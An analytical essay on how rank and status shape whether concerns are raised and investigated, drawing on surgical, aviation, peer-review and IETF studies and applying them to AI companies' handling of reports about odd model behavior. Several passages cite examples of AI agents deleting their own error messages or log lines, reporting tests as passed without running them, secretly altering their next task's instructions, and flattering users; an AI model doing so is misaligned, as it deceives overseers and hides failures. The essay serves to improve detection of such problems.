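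Rank should also count only where senior people are more likely to be right. Companies promote people for shipping products and managing teams as well as for noticing odd model behavior, and many senior people read few transcripts. A head of infrastructure who has used a model for an afternoon and thinks it has started to flatter users deserves about as much trust on this as anyone else who has used it for that long. If colleagues trust senior people for their competence rather than their status, that influence should fall away outside the senior person's field, but the bomber pilots kept theirs. A record of how often each person's past concerns proved right would be a better guide than rank, but it takes time to build, and new employees don't have one.

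### Forty hours a week

The argument from competence also depends on the company knowing how often each group is right. In a hypothetical company, an investigation takes 10 hours of staff time and always finds the problem if there is one, while missing a real problem leads to 200 hours of repairs later. Investigating a report with probability p of being right saves 200p hours of repairs on average, so a report is worth investigating when 200p is more than 10, or p is above 5%.

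The team has 40 hours a week, enough for four investigations. Twelve reports arrive each week, six from senior staff, whose reports are right 30% of the time, and six from junior staff, whose reports the company believes are right 10% of the time. All twelve are above the 5% threshold, but the company sensibly uses all four investigations on senior reports.

Now suppose that junior staff are in fact right 35% of the time, perhaps because they spend all day with the transcripts.

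| Average per week | Juniors right 10% of the time, as the company believes | Juniors right 35% of the time, as in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems found in four senior reports | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Real problems found if four junior reports had the slots | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Real problems missed when seniors get all the slots | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Later cost of the missed problems | 240 hours | 540 hours |
| Net saving from 80 more hours of investigation | 160 hours | 460 hours |

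The company never investigates a junior report, so it never finds out how often junior staff are right. After a year it has results from about 200 senior reports, which confirm that senior staff are right 30% of the time, and none from junior ones. Everyone acted reasonably given what they believed. Sociologists of science call a related pattern the Matthew effect, in which recognition goes to people who already have it.

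Investigating a few junior reports would settle the matter, but the company's own figures make that look wasteful. Each slot moved from a senior to a junior report seems to lose 0.2 of a real problem, or 40 hours. A manager would have to accept that loss every week for 20 weeks before the results were convincing, and few managers under pressure to cut false alarms would volunteer to do so. By then, the company would have found about seven real problems in 20 junior reports, when it had expected two.

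The false belief does more damage by limiting the budget than by changing which reports are investigated first. Giving the four slots to junior reports would find only 0.2 more real problems a week, which is worth 40 hours. Investigating all twelve reports would save a net 460 hours, but the company thinks it would save only 160 and may well put off adding investigators. With 120 hours a week, the team would investigate every report, so rank would not affect the selection even if everyone still thought poorly of junior staff.

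The example is harsher than real life because it ignores the chance that the company will notice its mistake. Missed problems cause damage, and with more than two a week from junior reports alone, somebody might notice that a junior employee had warned about most of them. But they would have to connect each later failure with the right dropped report. If the repair team and the triage team never speak, the company may blame the damage on bad luck.

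### Telling the explanations apart

A manager may dismiss a junior employee's concern without thinking about rank. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* suggests that organizations should look at managers' authority and incentives before blaming their egos. A manager who is judged by this month's results and can't order a change has little reason to look for problems. There can be even less reason to pursue a concern about another team's system. Detert and colleagues observe that speaking up to another unit's leader may help that unit without benefiting the speaker's own.

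Some of the cases at OpenAI fit one explanation better than the others. When two employees complained about missing monitoring, executives responded by talking about release dates, which points to schedule pressure. The testers who found ChatGPT slightly off had weak evidence. The explanation for Objective-See's stalled bug report depends on whether strangers' reports from the same week were still waiting when Wardle's friends stepped in. Accident researchers would also ask about structural secrecy and about normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign because earlier instances caused no visible harm.

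Several causes can act on one concern. Limited capacity forces a choice, for instance, and status may then decide it. The most useful comparison is with the same report from a senior person:

| Explanation | What a dismissed concern would look like | Would a senior sender have done better? | What would change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Reviewers who can't see the sender's name grade it as highly as senior reports that the company investigated | Yes, even outside their own field | Hiding the name, or showing the sender's good track record |
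| Fear | The written version is late, anonymous or much vaguer than what the sender told friends | Only if they felt safer | Protection that staff believe in |
| Unclear ownership | Several teams saw it and none recorded a decision | Only if they took charge of it themselves | One named person who has to decide |
| Schedule pressure | It arrived shortly before a launch, and the reply was about dates | Only if they could move the date | A launch delay for some other reason |
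| Weak evidence | Reviewers grade it low without knowing who sent it or what happened later | Not with the same evidence | A rerun that reproduces the behavior |
| Limited capacity | Triage staff thought it worth investigating, but it never left the queue | Yes, if the queue favors rank | More investigators, or a quiet week |

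## Experiments and workplace studies on rank and speaking up

Researchers have tested some of these explanations directly, mostly in hospitals, where rank is clear and a mistake can hurt a patient within minutes. Far more of their work is about who speaks up than about who gets listened to.

### A surgeon who gives the wrong order

Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, used a simulator to teach 55 medical students two basic steps of keyhole surgery, burning the tissue and then cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged 28 randomly chosen students with remarks such as "Your opinion is important," and instructed the other 27 to do as they were told and save their questions for next time. Later in the operation, the surgeon ordered every student to cut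 without burning first.

Barzallo Salazar and colleagues counted a student as speaking up only if the student questioned the order and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 points would be a large effect for a few sentences from a surgeon.

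The surgeon outranked the students by the same amount in both groups, so the trial measured the effect of a superior's manner, not rank. Because there was no neutral group, it is unclear whether encouragement made the students more willing to speak up or the curt surgeon silenced students who would mostly have spoken up anyway. Five of the encouraged students still obeyed an order that contradicted what they had just learned.

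Murphy's *To err is human. To speak up?* describes a study of residents, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty. They were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behavior by an attending physician, who supervises them, than by a nurse or another resident.

In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, researchers asked doctors and nurses in cancer care to imagine seeing various errors and broken rules. Depending on the case, 45% to 96% said they would speak up. They were least willing to mention that a colleague had forgotten to disinfect their hands. Lower-ranking staff found the decision harder and felt much more uncomfortable about it. But once the researchers accounted for that discomfort, staff without a managerial role were no more hesitant than managers. Potential harm to the patient affected people's answers only slightly more than their own discomfort did.

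These answers were about hypothetical cases, and people probably overestimate how willing they would be to speak up. Still, if rank keeps people quiet mainly by making them uncomfortable, a company could reduce that discomfort without changing anyone's job title.

### Leaders who feel powerful

A leader's feeling of power can also keep teammates quiet. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three experiments on this effect. In one, 20 student teams simulated climbing Mount Everest, with members holding different information about weather, health and supplies. Beforehand, some leaders, chosen at random, wrote a few sentences about a time they had power over someone, to make them feel powerful. Teammates later estimated that these leaders had talked 33% of the time, compared with 19% for the other leaders, and rated them less open to ideas. These leaders'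 teams reached 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

In another experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Everyone had the same 45 clues, but each team also had eight clues that only one member had seen, and a team was unlikely to find the killer without sharing those. One member of each team wrote either about having power or about a trip to the supermarket. In half the teams, that member also wore a nametag reading "LEADER". Among the teams with a named leader, 75% identified the killer if the leader had written about the supermarket, but only 25% if the leader had written about power. In teams without a named leader, the writing exercise made no clear difference. People who had written about power behaved a little more bossily whether or not they wore the nametag, but they talked noticeably more than others only if they wore it. Tost and colleagues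 concluded that teammates give way to a domineering person when that person has a title.

OpenAI's leaders had a similar problem in July 2026, when they did not know about the message board that the company's own responders had found. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an executive who dominated discussion kept the two pieces of information apart, but a meeting in which the most senior person does most of the talking is a poor way to combine such information.

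In the last experiment, 38 teams of four had to choose a chief financial officer. As before, leaders who felt powerful talked more than other leaders, 35% of the time compared with 24%. The difference nearly vanished, to 28% and 26%, when the leader's instructions included a statement that every member had something unique to contribute. If that result is right, adding such a statement is a very easy way to keep leaders who feel powerful from talking more.

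This conclusion may not be right. In the murder mystery, 3 of the 12 teams with powerful leaders found the answer (25%), compared with 9 of the 12 other teams (75%). If two more of the powerful leaders' teams had solved it, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The writing exercise also made participants, who were mostly students, feel powerful only briefly. That is very different from the experience of a vice president who has decided promotions for years.

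Another reason for caution is that Harvard revoked the tenure of one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, in May 2025 after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Many Co-Authors, a project about Gino's joint papers, has asked her collaborators whether she was involved in collecting the data and whether they ever had access to the raw files. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with these three experiments, but a company should want other people to repeat them before it relies on the results.

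### What a warning does for the person who gives it

In a survey and two experiments, Weiss and Morrison (2019, *Speaking up and moving up*) found that people gave higher status to employees who spoke up than to those who did not. In all three studies this was partly because speakers seemed confident and competent, and in two of them also because they seemed helpful. People often keep quiet because they expect the opposite, that colleagues will think less of them for speaking up.

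Weiss and Morrison defined speaking up broadly enough to include suggestions, opinions and concerns, so their encouraging result may not apply to the engineer who found the deleted log lines. In *The social consequences of voice*, McClean, Martin and colleagues separated suggestions from warnings in a three-wave field study and an experiment. People who made suggestions gained status among their peers, which made them more likely to emerge as leaders, but people who gave warnings got no such benefit. Men who made suggestions gained the most.

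McClean and colleagues found that warnings did not raise people's status, which is different from finding that warnings lowered it. But an ambitious engineer with one free afternoon would still gain more by proposing a tool for reading transcripts than by establishing that the current agent hides its failures. Over a few years, the company would promote people who are good at making suggestions, and those people would then decide what to do about other people's warnings.

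Rosen cites research in which colleagues and supervisors thought better of people who shared good ideas and worse of people who shared poor ones, particularly if they did it often. This could hurt the reputation of anyone whose job is to look for anomalies. Suppose one tester reports 20 oddities in a year, of which 2 are real problems and 18 are ordinary bugs. A second tester reports 2, and 1 of them is real. The first tester has found twice as many real problems, but colleagues may remember that tester mainly for the 18 false alarms.

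### Intensive care units and airline crews

The best-known field research on this subject grew out of Edmondson's puzzling 1996 result on drug errors. To directly study people's willingness to report mistakes, Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company for a 1999 paper on psychological safety. Teams with more psychological safety also showed more of what Edmondson called learning behavior, such as asking for help, talking about errors and seeking feedback.

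Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, asked staff in intensive care units how psychologically safe they felt. In a talk for the Rotman School of Management, Edmondson described a sample of 1,100 physicians, nurses and respiratory therapists (who look after patients' breathing) from 26 hospitals. Physicians felt safest and respiratory therapists least safe, so professional status predicted psychological safety fairly well across the whole sample.

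Nembhard and Edmondson then compared the units and found that the gap between professions was smaller where leaders invited other people's contributions and showed that they appreciated them. The researchers call this leader inclusiveness. An inclusive physician might ask the respiratory therapist what they noticed overnight, and thank them even when the answer is inconvenient.

A later study of intensive care staff also linked leader inclusiveness to greater psychological safety and job strain to less, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The examples of inclusive behavior there include explaining the reasons for a decision and admitting uncertainty so that others have room to disagree. In the last two weeks before a launch, staff at an AI company are under a lot of strain and leaders have little time to explain their decisions.

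Surveys like these can't establish that inclusive leaders make staff feel safe. A nurse who is happy at work may rate both the leader and the team highly, and units with good staff may attract good leaders. The experiment with the encouraging surgeon helps address this problem because the researchers randomly assigned who got the encouraging surgeon. The two kinds of study have different weaknesses but similar findings, which makes alternative explanations such as general job satisfaction less convincing.

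Leaders may also not know how they come across. For *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, obstetricians at one academic hospital acted out five scripted lapses, some errors of judgment and others unprofessional behavior, in front of colleagues who thought the obstetricians were ordinary participants in a simulation. Afterwards, 12 of the hospital's faculty members reflected in interviews on how they encouraged or discouraged speaking up. The article criticizes researchers for concentrating on making subordinates braver. Training trials such as *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* take that approach.

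Airlines have trained crews for decades to speak up, but crew members still often stay silent. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 crew members about occasions when they could have spoken up. The crew members reported staying silent on half of those occasions. Silence was most common among first officers, who are second in command in the cockpit, and pursers, who are in charge of the cabin crew.

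Flight attendants were no quieter than the pursers above them, so silence did not simply increase as rank fell. This may be because first officers and pursers deal with the captain directly, which gives them more to lose from a bad relationship and more occasions to damage it. Team leads and middle managers are in the equivalent position in an AI company. A first-year engineer may happily tell a manager about odd log lines, but the manager may find it much harder to tell the vice president in charge of the launch. A company that surveyed only its newest staff would miss the managers' reluctance.

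### Whose input managers credit

The studies above measured whether people spoke up or felt able to. *Who Gets Credit for Input?* (Howell, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) instead measured what supervisors noticed, in a study of 693 employees in 89 credit union units. Employees rated how often they spoke up, and supervisors rated how often each employee gave input and how valuable it was. The researchers could then compare supervisors' ratings of employees who said they had spoken up equally often.

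Supervisors gave more credit to employees from the ethnic majority, full-time staff and people at the center of the office's informal networks. According to Brooks, in *You're Speaking Up. Why Isn't Your Boss Listening?*, they also favored people who had worked there for at least a year. Speaking up more often brought more recognition only to white employees and to those past their first year. A year later, people who had received less credit had lower performance ratings.

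Supervisors gave women more credit than men, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Harrison attributes this to men being the minority, since most of the supervisors and staff were women. This is plausible, though it is easy to think of such an explanation after seeing the results. If it is right, status depends on who is in the majority locally. A machine learning engineer might be taken very seriously in a research team and much less so in a meeting of security staff.

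Howell and colleagues' results are the best evidence here that people who put equal effort into speaking up do not get equal attention. They are weaker evidence that supervisors ignored equally good points, because no independent judge graded what people said. Newcomers may have made more suggestions that the credit union had already tried. Part-timers are also in the office less, so supervisors have fewer chances to hear them. These explanations are less convincing for the differences by ethnicity.

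The finding about centrality in the office network fits the OpenAI cases best, because employees whom colleagues already went to for advice had an advantage like the one Patrick Wardle got from having friends at the company.

Rosen describes research in which higher-status people took less care over their tone and so provoked negative reactions, while lower-status people who were polite and had their team's support did better. A famous researcher who writes "whoever trained this clearly wasn't paying attention" may get a worse response than a contractor who writes "could someone check whether this is intended?" Rosen also cites evidence that managers respond better to people they consider expert or credible and less well to complicated ideas, and that a colleague's public support makes an idea look better. A new kind of anomaly is usually complicated, so the person reporting it will need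 a colleague's support.

Still, Howell and colleagues measured only recognition, which is just part of the way to an investigation.

### The case for hierarchy

A clear hierarchy might do more good than harm overall by helping people coordinate, even if it makes some people quiet. Somebody has to decide which tests to stop, and a team in which everyone argues about everything may never stop any.

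*Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and were slightly less able to keep working together (−0.11), apparently because hierarchy created conditions for conflict. The study did not find the predicted benefit from better coordination.

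A correlation of −0.08 is tiny. If hierarchy and performance both followed a bell curve, a team with more hierarchy than average would still perform above average about 47 times in 100, and a team with less hierarchy about 53 times in 100. Nobody should reorganize a company over that. But averages can hide large differences between teams, and Greer and colleagues found two that matter for AI companies. Hierarchy did more damage in teams whose members had different skills, which describes any group of alignment, security and infrastructure staff. It looked better when the task was ambiguous, and deciding whether an agent is hiding something is about as ambiguous as tasks get. (They also reported extra damage in teams whose membership kept changing, but withdrew that conclusion after correcting a coding error.)

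Competition may make matters worse. In an interview with Walsh (2017), Greer said that a company's clear hierarchy makes people turn on one another when they face an outside threat. Executives at AI companies think about rivals constantly, so they usually face such a threat.

In *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and mortality in high-stakes teams* (2015), Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky analyzed records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers also died. The pattern appeared only in groups, not among solo climbers, which suggests that it had to do with how team members treated one another.

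The researchers measured the values of whole countries, so they did not know whether any particular climber saw bad weather coming and kept quiet. Countries also differ in wealth, equipment and choice of route, and statistical controls may not fully account for those differences. Still, the result suggests that the number of models launched on time is an incomplete measure of how well a company's hierarchy works, because, like the number of summits reached, it leaves out safety.

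### Fear or futility

Bienefeld and Grote found that airline crew members stayed silent mainly because they feared damaging relationships or being punished, or felt under operational pressure. These reasons suggest that fear is the main problem, while Rosen's evidence for apathy comes from a 2022 meta-analysis by Hao and colleagues. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a review of hospital studies, lists both the perceived safety and the perceived usefulness of speaking up among the factors that affect it.

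Jing, Wilkinson and Mowbray (2023), in *How difficulties in upward voice lead to lateral voice*, spoke with 16 doctors and nurses in two focus groups and interviewed 8 managers at a Chinese public hospital. Staff were reluctant to take problems to their superiors partly because managers had not responded in the past, which made speaking up seem futile, and partly because they mistrusted managers or feared losing face. Many told their peers instead. This was sometimes only venting, but it could also lead a group to form and take the problem to superiors together. Some staff also feared upsetting their peers and told no one.

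Employees whom an organization has ignored twice therefore have good reason not to try a third time. If managers give newcomers less credit, as they did at the credit unions, newcomers will learn faster than anyone else that speaking up is pointless. A later survey would show that junior staff rarely raise concerns, and a manager might mistake this for timidity.

Fear and futility also interact. Suppose people report an anomaly when the expected benefit outweighs the personal downside. Everyone values a proper investigation at 100 points and puts the awkwardness and risk of reporting at 10. The company then introduces protections that reduce that downside to 5.

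| | Chance that a report leads to an investigation | Expected benefit | Reports at a cost of 10? | Reports at a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | 30% | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| First-year engineer | 8% | 8 | No | Yes |
| Contractor | 2% | 2 | No | No |

All three are equally afraid, but only the senior researcher speaks up before the new protections are introduced. Afterwards the engineer does too, but the contractor still doesn't. If the company instead investigated 12% of contractors' reports, and the contractors knew it, the contractor would report even without the new protections. Real people don't make this calculation, and some will report a danger whatever the consequences for themselves. But the example explains how one study can find that fear matters most and another that futility does, since each may have sampled people at a different point in the table.

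### From operating rooms to AI companies

The medical students had just been taught that cutting before burning was wrong, but an engineer who finds missing log lines has had no such lesson, and the cause may be a badly worded instruction. *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016), a study based on interviews with 18 surgical residents, found that the quality of the evidence and the risk of harm both affected whether residents would question a supervisor's decision. At an AI company, the evidence and the risk are often unclear at first, so many people will say nothing for reasons that have little to do with rank.

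The student has only a few seconds to speak up before the surgeon expects a cut, while the engineer can sleep on a concern, rerun the jobs and ask a friend on another team. The extra time should make speaking up easier, and it lets the engineer look for stronger evidence when a concern is weak. It also lets the engineer put the matter off until nobody is using the model any more. Experiments that last an afternoon can't detect concerns that fade over six weeks.

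Much of the medical research is also about telling a boss that the boss has made a mistake. An engineer who reports an odd transcript is usually complaining about a model, and the manager may be as curious as the engineer. Rank should matter less in that case than it did in the operating room. It should matter more when the concern is about people, as it was when two OpenAI employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models. A concern about a model can become a concern about people as a launch approaches, because by then somebody senior has promised a date.

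Skilled AI researchers can find another job more easily than a medical student can find another medical school, so they may be less afraid to speak up. Contractors who grade a model's answers probably can't change jobs as easily, and employees with unvested shares have a reason to be careful. Much of the work at these companies also happens in writing, where a leader can't use up the time by talking, so the results on domineering leaders would apply much less to a ticket queue than to a launch meeting.

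Even with those reservations, the finding that an immediate superior's manner strongly affects whether people speak up seems the most likely to carry over. It appears in a randomized trial and in surveys of intensive care units, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to surgery. The earlier example, in which a low-standing concern had a 0.7 chance of getting past the manager and a 0.7 chance of getting past triage, gives a rough idea of the effect's size. If engineers voiced 82% of their concerns to an encouraging manager, the company would investigate 0.82 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 40% of them. If they voiced only 30% to a discouraging manager, it would investigate about 15%. The real effect is almost certainly smaller, because few managers stick to a script designed to be discouraging. Even on the encouraging manager's team, more than half of the concerns engineers voiced would be dropped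 before investigation, however friendly the manager was to them.

The studies are much less useful for understanding those later losses. Supervisors at a credit union judged all kinds of input, over months, from people they saw every day, whereas someone doing triage at an AI company judges a single written report, often from a stranger, and has to decide whether to spend money on it. Reviewing scientific papers and grant proposals is much more like triage, and researchers have been able to hide the names on submissions from reviewers and see what changes.

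## How standing shapes what scientists investigate

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that famous scientists get more credit than little-known ones for equally good work. The name refers to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have plenty receive more. In one of Merton's examples, a committee received a manuscript by the physicist and Nobel laureate Lord Rayleigh without his name on it and rejected it as the work of an eccentric. After learning who had written it, the committee decided that the paper had merit.

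Merton thought that fame brings scholars closer attention as well as more credit. Readers take special care over a famous scholar's work, and so get more out of it. Similarly, a manager who expects to find something in a well-known researcher's transcript would probably read further before giving up. Merton also thought that recognition gives eminent scientists the confidence to take on risky but important problems. Investigating an odd result that will probably turn out to be a bug is such a risk, and a first-year engineer is less able to risk wasting weeks on it.

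### One paper, three bylines

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested Merton's idea on a finance paper that two of them had written. Vernon Smith is a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. Smith and Inoua had not yet posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

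In the main comparison, the invitation gave no name, so reviewers agreed to read the paper before they knew anything about who wrote it. They sent back 313 reports:

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more willing to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although all reviewers saw the same data and conclusions. Getting past this first round matters because the journal has published 93% of the manuscripts it sent back for revision.

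Status characteristics theory would predict that a reviewer who can't judge the mathematics will defer somewhat to a well-known author. But these reviewers had the whole manuscript, and an author's name should matter less when a reader has that much evidence. If people who triage safety concerns also defer to standing when they have the full evidence, attaching the full transcript will help a junior engineer less than it should.

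This was only one paper, and few colleagues at any company differ in fame as much as Smith and Inoua. The penalty for being unknown was smaller when the invitation named Inoua. Reviewers who volunteered to read an unknown author's work judged it less harshly, and the difference from anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. An AI company might see a similarly reduced penalty if investigators could choose reports that interested them, but the reduction might disappear if a duty roster assigned the reports.

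An employer's name can apparently help a paper as much as an author's own name. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied 500 submissions to a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and let only one group see the authors' names and employers. Nearly every paper went to two reviewers from each group. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a favorable score by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, by 1.58 for papers from top universities, and by 2.10 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. If a paper would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favorable score, a famous author would raise that to about 35% and a top company to about 41%.

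Reviewers had some say in which papers they got, and those who could see the names leaned toward papers from top institutions. Some of them may have chosen papers by people whose work they already admired, so the scores may partly reflect that choice. Two reviewers who couldn't see the names agreed only loosely about the same paper (a correlation of 0.38), so its score also depended a good deal on who happened to read it. Similarly, how a strange transcript is judged probably depends a good deal on who is on triage duty when it comes in.

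Other studies of reviewing give mixed results. Tomkins and colleagues describe one by Peters and Ceci, who resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure institutions. Someone noticed in three cases, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine papers, often citing serious flaws in method. But reviewers are inconsistent and might have rejected some of the papers under the original names as well. In a much larger trial, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 economics papers to reviewers who either could or couldn't see who wrote them. Knowing who wrote a paper made no significant difference for authors from top or bottom institutions, but authors from middling ones did better when reviewers knew who they were, which doesn't fit the Matthew effect very well.

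*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names. But conferences choose their own rules, so those that hide names may differ in other ways.

### Too many proposals to read

Journal reviewers read the paper, but someone doing triage may see only a line or two before deciding whether to open the rest. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteer engineers write technical standards for the internet, had a similar problem in the early 2000s. Anyone could send it a proposal, and about 80 new or revised documents arrived each week, averaging 23 pages. A short email announced each one with its title, authors and summary.

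In *Status, Quality, and Attention*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) used a natural experiment to study how authors' names affect publication. When work piled up, clerical staff saved time by replacing some authors' names with "et al.", regardless of who the authors were. Simcoe and Waguespack compared what happened when the missing names belonged to prominent engineers and when they belonged to ordinary ones. They concluded that names explained up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates between the two groups.

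Their earlier draft, *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (2009), puts the share at two-thirds and describes the method. It counts authors as prominent if they had chaired an IETF working group, a job much like editing a journal. The IETF eventually published about 7% of the 3,719 proposals that people submitted on their own initiative. Having a chair among the named authors raised a proposal's chances of publication by about 10 percentage points. Leaving out the chair's name removed 6.6 of those points, beyond the drop for ordinary authors whose names were missing. The chair's name was still on the first page of the proposal, but many readers presumably never opened it.

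The draft also covers 1,326 proposals that working groups had, in effect, commissioned. The IETF published 47% of these, and leaving out a chair's name made no difference. Readers who had already decided a proposal was worth reading didn't need a famous name to persuade them. In an AI company, the name on a report would likewise matter most when many reports are waiting and nobody has committed to reading them.

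Attention may also have improved the proposals. Those that showed a chair's name came up on more of the IETF's mailing lists, where engineers suggest changes to drafts. Similarly, if five colleagues comment on a senior researcher's odd transcript and two of them rerun the job, that report will have better evidence than one that started out equally good but that nobody opened.

Favoring the chairs may have been sensible. If their names had been getting weak proposals published, later authors should have cited the chairs' published proposals less than other people's. Simcoe and Waguespack found no clear sign of this. Other IETF documents cited the chairs' work more, patents cited it about as often, and the results for academic journals were inconclusive. The researchers tentatively concluded that a name was a useful guide to quality. But citations may also reflect fame, and only 127 proposals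 in the main sample were missing a chair's name. The test also covers only published work, so it can't detect good proposals from unknown engineers that expired because nobody read them.

### Questions that outsiders avoid

Standing may also discourage scientists from studying a subject before they have written anything for others to judge. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths prevail mainly because their opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared about 3,000 narrow research areas that had lost one of these scientists with 31,000 similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive.

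After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area than they otherwise would have, while other scientists published 8.6% more. Within five years the extra papers had made up for the missing ones. Papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% by citations became about 38% more common, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the area before. They worked on its central topics but drew on ideas from elsewhere.

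In the five years before they died, only 3 of the 452 stars sat on the US government panels that judge grant applications, so few could have used that position to keep outsiders out. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They also found some evidence that fewer outsiders entered a field when the star's close collaborators controlled grants or journals.

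The 8.6% overstates the gain to science as a whole, because the newcomers would presumably have published something in another area, and it doesn't show that biology is better off without its best scientists. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields that work differently from the life sciences. Still, something similar could happen in an AI company even if no manager dismisses a concern. An infrastructure engineer who sees a model behaving oddly may assume that the well-known alignment researchers have already looked into it, or may not want to argue with them about what it means. The engineer then reports nothing, and the researchers never learn that they put anyone off.

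The way a team divides its work may also affect what it notices. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied 89,575 papers that stated what each author did. They counted people as leaders if they took on tasks such as designing the research, interpreting the results or writing the paper. They then calculated the share of leaders on each team, so a ten-person team with two leaders scores 0.2. They trained a model on these papers and used it to estimate the score for another 16.4 million.

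Flatter teams more often combined topics that rarely appear together. Hierarchical teams tended to develop existing ideas, and their papers got more citations within ten years but fewer after twenty. Individual scientists' work showed the same differences when they moved between flat and hierarchical teams of similar size.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell cause from effect. A team with a strange idea may need everyone's help to work it out, while a team extending a known method can easily split up the tasks. Combining topics in an unusual way is also very different from noticing that an agent has deleted its own error messages. But on the hierarchical teams they studied, many of the people who collected and analyzed the data had no part in interpreting it. A contractor who reads a thousand transcripts and only fills in the boxes a researcher designed is in much the same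 position. If there is no box for "deleted the evidence", the contractor may mark the task complete and move on.

### Research that nobody does

Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, describe research that nobody funds or finishes even though outside groups believe it would benefit the public. They argue that because powerful institutions set the agenda, research tends to follow those institutions' assumptions and interests. They call this only a tendency, because research has many funders, and powerful people disagree with one another.

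One of their cases concerns chlorine compounds that had polluted the Great Lakes. US and Canadian regulators assessed each chemical individually and restricted only those proven harmful. Campaigners and an advisory body to the two governments answered that there were thousands, far too many to test one by one. They wanted to presume that the whole class was dangerous and make industry show which chemicals were safe and essential. An industry representative insisted that scientists had to look at each product separately. The regulators' rules made research on the whole class, and a systematic search for alternatives to chlorine, seem pointless.

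One weakness of the idea of undone science is that any campaigner can apply it to a favorite project. Most studies that nobody has done are probably not worth doing. Frickel and colleagues relied mainly on interviews and observation, and they present their work as exploratory.

An AI company that examines one anomaly at a time could miss a general problem, as the regulators did. Suppose one team finds missing log lines, another finds an agent that reported a test as passed without running it, and a third catches a model quietly changing the instructions for its next task. Each team closes its ticket as a minor bug because nobody is responsible for asking whether the model hides its failures in general. Senior people usually decide which general questions get a team and which behaviors get a test. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so its testers could report only a feeling.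 When a company rejects a junior employee's concern for lack of evidence, the evidence may be missing because of a senior person's earlier decision.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

People in charge can also make too much of an anomaly. The OPERA experiment at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory detected neutrinos, tiny particles that pass through almost everything, sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva, about 730 kilometers away. In 2011 the neutrinos seemed to arrive sooner than light would have, which the known laws of physics don't allow. Light covers that distance in about 2.4 thousandths of a second, so even a very small timing fault could produce a false result.

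OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, announced the finding on September 22, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, presented it the next day. The Christian Science Monitor's *Head of 'faster-than-light' neutrinos team resigns* reports that the team said independent researchers needed to check the measurement, and VOA reports that Ereditato urged other scientists to challenge it. Neither he nor Autiero claimed to have overturned physics. Inside OPERA, some members had wanted to spend longer looking for errors, while others thought outside groups could help only if they knew about the result. Luca Stanco, who led the University of Padua group, thought the result was too preliminary and did not sign the first draft of the paper.

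Five months later, on February 22, 2012, OPERA admitted to two possible sources of error (Scientific American, *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*). The likely cause was a faulty cable connection (Cold Facts, *Leaders of faster-than-light experiment step down*, 2012). Another experiment, LVD, helped OPERA confirm the timing problem (Strassler, *OPERA's Timing Issue Confirmed?*, 2012). After the team corrected both errors, the neutrinos' speed matched that of light.

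On March 29 the leaders of OPERA's member groups held a vote of no confidence. Gizmodo, citing the journal *Science*, reports that 16 of the 29 voted against the leadership. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds to pass, but Ereditato and Autiero resigned anyway.

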